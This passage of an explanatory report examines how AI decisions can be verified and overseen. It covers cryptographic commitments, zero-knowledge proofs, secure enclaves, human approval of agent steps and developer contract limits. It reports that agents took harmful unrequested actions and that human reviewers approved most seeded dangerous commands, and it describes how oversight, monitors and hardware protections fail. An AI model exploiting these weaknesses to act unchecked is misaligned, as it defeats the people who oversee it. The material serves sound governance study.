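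If a claimant appealed in October, the developer would show the file to an expert bound to secrecy, who would recompute the string. A match would prove that this was the file from January. For a model with 70 billion parameters, which fills about 140 gigabytes, the computation would take less than two and a half minutes on a server that processes a gigabyte a second.

The agency could commit to its own settings in the same way, but settings with few possible values need extra protection. If the threshold for recommending refusal is a two-decimal number from 0.00 to 1.00, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The agency should therefore append a long random number to the threshold before computing the fingerprint, and reveal both later.

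A commitment stops the developer from substituting a different file afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the committed file was the model that refused the claim. The developer could have committed to one model and run another.

### Proving an output without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It convinces an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For one benefits claim, it would work roughly like this:

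1. The developer breaks the model's calculation into millions or billions of additions and multiplications. The inspector knows the claim, the recommendation and the January commitment, but not the weights or the intermediate results.
2. The developer encodes all those results in polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 7, but vastly longer) and commits to them. If every step is correct, certain equations between the polynomials hold for every value of *x*. One wrong step makes at least one equation fail almost everywhere.
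3. The inspector picks a value of *x* at random, which the developer couldn't have known in advance.
4. The developer answers with the polynomials' values at that point, disguised so that they reveal nothing about the weights, and the inspector checks the equations.

One random check is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the inspector chooses from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false calculation has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of passing. Software usually derives the random value from a fingerprint of the developer's own commitments, so the inspector doesn't have to be online. The January commitment also has to be in a mathematical form that the proof can use, and an ordinary file fingerprint generally isn't.

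Proofs take far longer than the calculations they confirm. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) cut the time for GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019, to less than 25 seconds. Leading commercial models are probably far larger than either, and their developers seldom publish the sizes.

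Proving all 1,200 daily claims at 15 minutes each would take 300 hours of computing, or 13 graphics processors running day and night. The inspector could instead pick 50 claims at random after the agency had logged the recommendations. Proving those would take 12.5 hours, or about $25 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If 5 per cent of the logged recommendations weren't what the committed model would have produced, a sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it.

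These proof systems calculate in whole numbers, so the developer would have to serve a rounded version of the model, which could change a few borderline scores. The developer would also have to remove or record any randomness in the output. The proof covers only the input the model received. If the agency's software misread a payslip before sending the claim, the developer could still truthfully prove that it had run the correct model, even though the income figure was wrong.

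Proofs take much less computation for simple models, which many agencies use for risk scores. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues took about four minutes to prove how accurately a 1,029-node decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) had classified 5,000 cases. A benefits inspector could use such a proof to check a developer's stated error rate on claims that experts had already decided, without seeing the tree.

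### Running the audit inside secure hardware

For large models, secure hardware is currently more practical. In August 2026, Google DeepMind ran what it called the world's first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their test questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including GPT-2.

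The audit takes place in an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. Both sides first agree on the program that will run there. The chip then produces an attestation, a fingerprint of the loaded program signed with a key the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the attestation before releasing the key to its own encrypted data, which is the weights for the model's owner and the questions for the inspector. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only results that both sides have approved come out.

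A benefits inspector could use the enclave to run the model on 500 real claims that experts have already decided, and receive only the error rate. The foreign developer wouldn't see the test claims, so it couldn't read the claimants' bank statements or correct the model's answers. The enclave could also check the weights against the January commitment. To show that the same model handles the daily claims, the developer would have to run its ordinary service in an enclave too, and attach an attestation to each recommendation.

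The extra computing seems modest. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's secure mode, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7 per cent, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Isaac and colleagues give no cost for their pilot. Expert time may be the larger expense, because someone has to check that the enclave does what its operator promises. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing a different secure AI service, run by Google, and their review excluded the underlying platform based on AMD's secure chips (NCC Group, 2025).

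Secure hardware also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever can physically reach the machine. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections, using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access, which a cloud company has but an outside thief would struggle to get. In the August pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. There is no sign that it interfered, but a benefits inspector would do better to use a data centre that the developer doesn't run.

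| Method | What it could prove at the benefits agency | What it leaves open | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The file produced in October is the one from January | Whether that model processed the claim | Minutes of computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this recommendation for this input | Whether the input matched the claimant's documents | Under 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model (2024) |
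| Secure hardware | A particular model's error rate on hidden test claims | Whether anyone tampered with the hardware | Usually under 7 per cent more computing time, plus expert review |

### A proof stops at the screen

All three methods prove facts about software. The agency could extend them to the caseworker's screen. For example, each caseworker could sign decisions with a personal digital key, and the claims software could run in an enclave that accepts a signature only after the bank statement has been open for a minute. An inspector could then be almost certain that the right model made the recommendation, that the statement was on the screen, and that someone signed with the caseworker's key, but could not tell whether the caseworker had read the statement.

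Kroll and colleagues' approach works when an organisation can write down its rule in advance and then prove that it followed the rule. The agency employs caseworkers for cases where the written rule goes wrong, so their judgment doesn't follow a rule that a proof could check.

If the software sends the inspector a fingerprint of each caseworker's first opinion before showing the recommendation, nobody can later rewrite that opinion to match the model. But a caseworker in a hurry could enter "pay" on every claim, wait for the recommendation and copy it, and every proof would still be valid.

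## Can the duty be met when machines decide faster than people can review?

The benefits agency's four caseworkers have 1,200 of the model's answers to review each day. They would have far more to review if the agency replaced the model with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps and operates other software along the way. For each claim, the agent might read the documents, look up tax records, write to the claimant, update the file and order or refuse a payment. At 40 steps per claim, it would take 48,000 steps a day. The caseworkers have 100,800 working seconds a day between them, which would leave 2.1 seconds to review each step.

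The agency could make the agent wait for approval, because no claimant needs a decision within a second. A deployer can always meet a duty of prior approval by hiring enough people. But if approving each step took 30 seconds, the agency would need about 57 caseworkers, more than twice as many as it would need to give every claim a careful nine-minute review.

Even if they were hired, a single step would still reveal very little. Opening a tax record looks harmless, and so does marking an income as confirmed. If the agent opened the wrong person's record, a caseworker who approves the two steps separately may never notice.

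### How often users approve an agent's requests

The best published figures come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

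The 97 per cent figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a seeded test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

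An automated check by an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. On these figures, a person who approves every step adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But a model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

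Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. An inspector could read such settings without access to the model. If the benefits agency's settings let the agent run any program without asking, the agency can't claim that a person approved each action.

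Since August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. The check hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Even if the check works well, it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a person's approval. It would also be harder to inspect. An inspector can use seeded cases to measure a caseworker's catch rate without the developer's help, but would need at least black-box access to the model to measure the catch rate of an automated check.

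### What Singapore asks for instead

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), launched in January and last updated in June, is guidance with no penalties. In it, IMDA asks organisations to choose the points at which an agent must stop for a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as making a payment or deleting data, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's task. Users can add their own, such as any purchase above a certain sum.

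IMDA also advises that the approval request be short, make the risk clear and leave out raw logs. For a complex task, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, which fits Anthropic's finding that users push back on plans far more than on single commands. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring written reasons whether the reviewer approves or rejects. Poland's employment service asked its counsellors for reasons only when they disagreed with the algorithm, which made agreeing easier.

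Organisations should audit reviewers by tracking their override rates and response times and looking for those whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If no reviewer is reachable, the software should refuse the action by default. That rule is sensible for a payment, but a benefits agency would have to decide how to apply it when the AI agent's next action is to restore someone's income.

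IMDA sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Each organisation also decides for itself which actions count as irreversible, and it has a financial reason to include few.

### Four alternatives and their evidence

If the benefits agent stops only before refusing a claim, and it proposes 300 refusals a day, each one could get 336 seconds of a caseworker's time, four times the original 84. Wrong payments would go out unreviewed, on the assumption that the agency can recover them. An inspector can test that assumption by following a few overpayments to see whether the agency got the money back and how repayment affected the claimant.

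Limits set in advance restrict what the agent can do. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware then blocks and logs any attempt to exceed those limits. IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt, especially for riskier actions, because a model may not follow them. A cap of 350 refusals a day would stop a benefits agent that suddenly refused everyone, but it would still allow 300 mistaken refusals.

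Under sampling, the agent acts freely and people examine some of its work afterwards. For an agent, it makes sense to sample whole claims. If reading all 40 steps takes 20 minutes, the four caseworkers can examine 84 claims a day, or 7 per cent. A fault that affects one claim in 100 would have a 58 per cent chance of appearing in a day's sample and would almost certainly appear within a working week, by which time it would have affected about 60 claimants.

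The last alternative makes a named person answerable for the results. In another of IMDA's case studies, each application has a "use case owner", who remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring that human oversight is in place.

| Alternative | Evidence it leaves | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-stakes or irreversible steps | Approval times, reasons and the list of steps that require approval | Whether the person judged independently |
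| Limits set in advance | Permission settings, blocked attempts, the inspector's own attempt to exceed a limit | Whether decisions within the limits were right |
| Sampling afterwards | Error rates from claims that people examined in full | Rare faults, and harm before discovery |
| A named person | Written responsibilities, the reports that person received and what they did about them | Whether any particular decision was right |

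An inspector can collect nearly all of this evidence from the deployer. Whether the arrangement is lawful depends on the mandate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system and stop it, so good limits and a working stop could meet much of that requirement. Under the GDPR, a refusal outside the reviewed sample is still a solely automated decision. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two higher levels, and only approval before each decision, among the four alternatives, can satisfy that.

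### Should the law rely on individual reviewers?

Some financial regulators doubt that the duty can be met at that speed. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop.

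British banking already has rules of this kind. Since 2016, banks have had to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can fine a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. A similar rule for the benefits agency would let an inspector ask whether the responsible director had ever seen a catch rate and, if it was 13.6 per cent, what they did about it. An inspector can establish what a director read and signed much more easily than what a caseworker was thinking.

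Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, also objects to mandates for individual oversight as unfair. A law that requires people to do something they can't do reliably almost guarantees that they will fail, then makes them a "liability sponge" for the system's faults. Social workers can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a risk score before a tragedy, or for enforcing discrimination if they follow a discriminatory score.

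Htin would put the duties on organisations. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around human abilities and train people on the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. That would help people who can't see inside a model, but a developer with a bad model might still avoid liability if its paperwork was complete. Htin also wants deployers to give reviewers uncertainty scores and visual explanations, which have had mixed results in experiments.

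Green, whose 2021 survey found little evidence to support oversight policies, proposed a two-stage form of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review that justification, and the agency couldn't adopt the system without approval.

At the benefits agency, this would mean running a trial with real caseworkers and planted errors before renting the model. If the caseworkers caught only one error in seven, the agency couldn't use their review to justify using an unreliable model. An inspector could check the trial without the model's weights, and the agency would have to produce the evidence before anyone was harmed. But the agency would need to repeat the trial to keep its approval current whenever the developer changed the model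 or the agency cut its staff. Green wrote about governments, and it is less clear who would approve a private employer's system.

All these institutional safeguards work on averages. A claimant whose rent money stopped because the agent opened someone else's tax record is not helped by learning that the error rate is 2 per cent, or that a director is answerable for it. They need someone who can look at their case and restore the payment.

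This is a strong argument for complaint review, which also takes far less staff time than approving every step. If one in 20 of the 300 people refused each day complained, reviewing those 15 complaints at an hour each would take 15 of the four caseworkers' 28 working hours. But anyone who didn't complain would get no review, and by the estimate in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, hardly any patients appeal. Agents also make corrections harder, because one mistake can spread into letters, debt records and other agencies' databases. To have real power to correct a case, a reviewer needs a list of everything the agent changed. An inspector can test that power by asking the reviewer to undo a test claim completely.

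The two approaches serve different purposes, so a law could use both. It could require an institution to provide evidence before it uses a system, and still let anyone who objects to a decision take it to a person with authority. Neither requirement depends on a person approving 48,000 steps a day, which no one can do.

### Weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for human review because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while a benefits agency can make its AI agent wait for a reviewer. A complaint procedure also can't remedy a wrong decision to fire.

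The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. It permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, and defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the weapon and decide where, when and against what to use it.

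Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting a base from incoming missiles, are exempt from this review. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions. The weapons must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive thus relies mainly on named officials and limits set in advance. The evidence of compliance consists of approvals, test reports and training records, most of which outsiders will never see.

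Compliance with a treaty that required human control would be even harder to prove. The same drone could be remotely controlled or autonomous depending on its software, which a state could change after an inspection and would refuse to reveal anyway. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that inspectors examine records of who ordered each attack instead of the weapon's software.

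For every use of force, the state would record what the operator saw and which commands they gave. It would keep the record secret but give the treaty's inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, like the one that protects a decision log. If another state alleged that a machine had chosen a target by itself, the accused state would show the inspectors only the record of that attack, and they would check that it matched the fingerprint and that a person had given the order.

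The scheme would make it difficult for a state to invent an operator after an attack. Inspectors would still have to find out about attacks for which the state deposited nothing, perhaps from wreckage or witnesses. A false record prepared in advance would also match its fingerprint. An operator who approved a target two seconds after it appeared would satisfy the requirement for a human order, although the record would show how quickly the approval came.

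### Can a developer limit autonomous use by contract?

Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the company's model Claude for work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Because Defense Department Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, that language could allow uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

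Anthropic refused the change on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth directed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to designate the company a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon maintains that the military decides how to use its tools within the law. According to a declaration by Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful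 military uses of a critical system.

Anthropic held that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first of two procurement laws. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

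On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the second law. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the judges had stressed at the hearing in May that the model was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented. In the Californian case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

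On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. No decision on the request is publicly known as of early December, so the September ruling stands.

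Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could enforce its limits, but the Californian record suggests that it would struggle to. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how it used Claude, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. It could then have sued or withheld the next model, but the events of February show that a customer this powerful can harm a supplier that refuses its terms.

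A developer that hosts its own model is in a better position to enforce review. Suppose the benefits agency's contract requires a caseworker to approve each refusal before the agent continues. If the agent's next request always arrives half a second after it proposes a refusal, the developer can tell that nobody read the claim, and it can cut off the agency's access. But it would be acting against a paying customer, and if the request arrived after five minutes instead, the developer would know only that the agent had waited, not whether a caseworker had read the claim.
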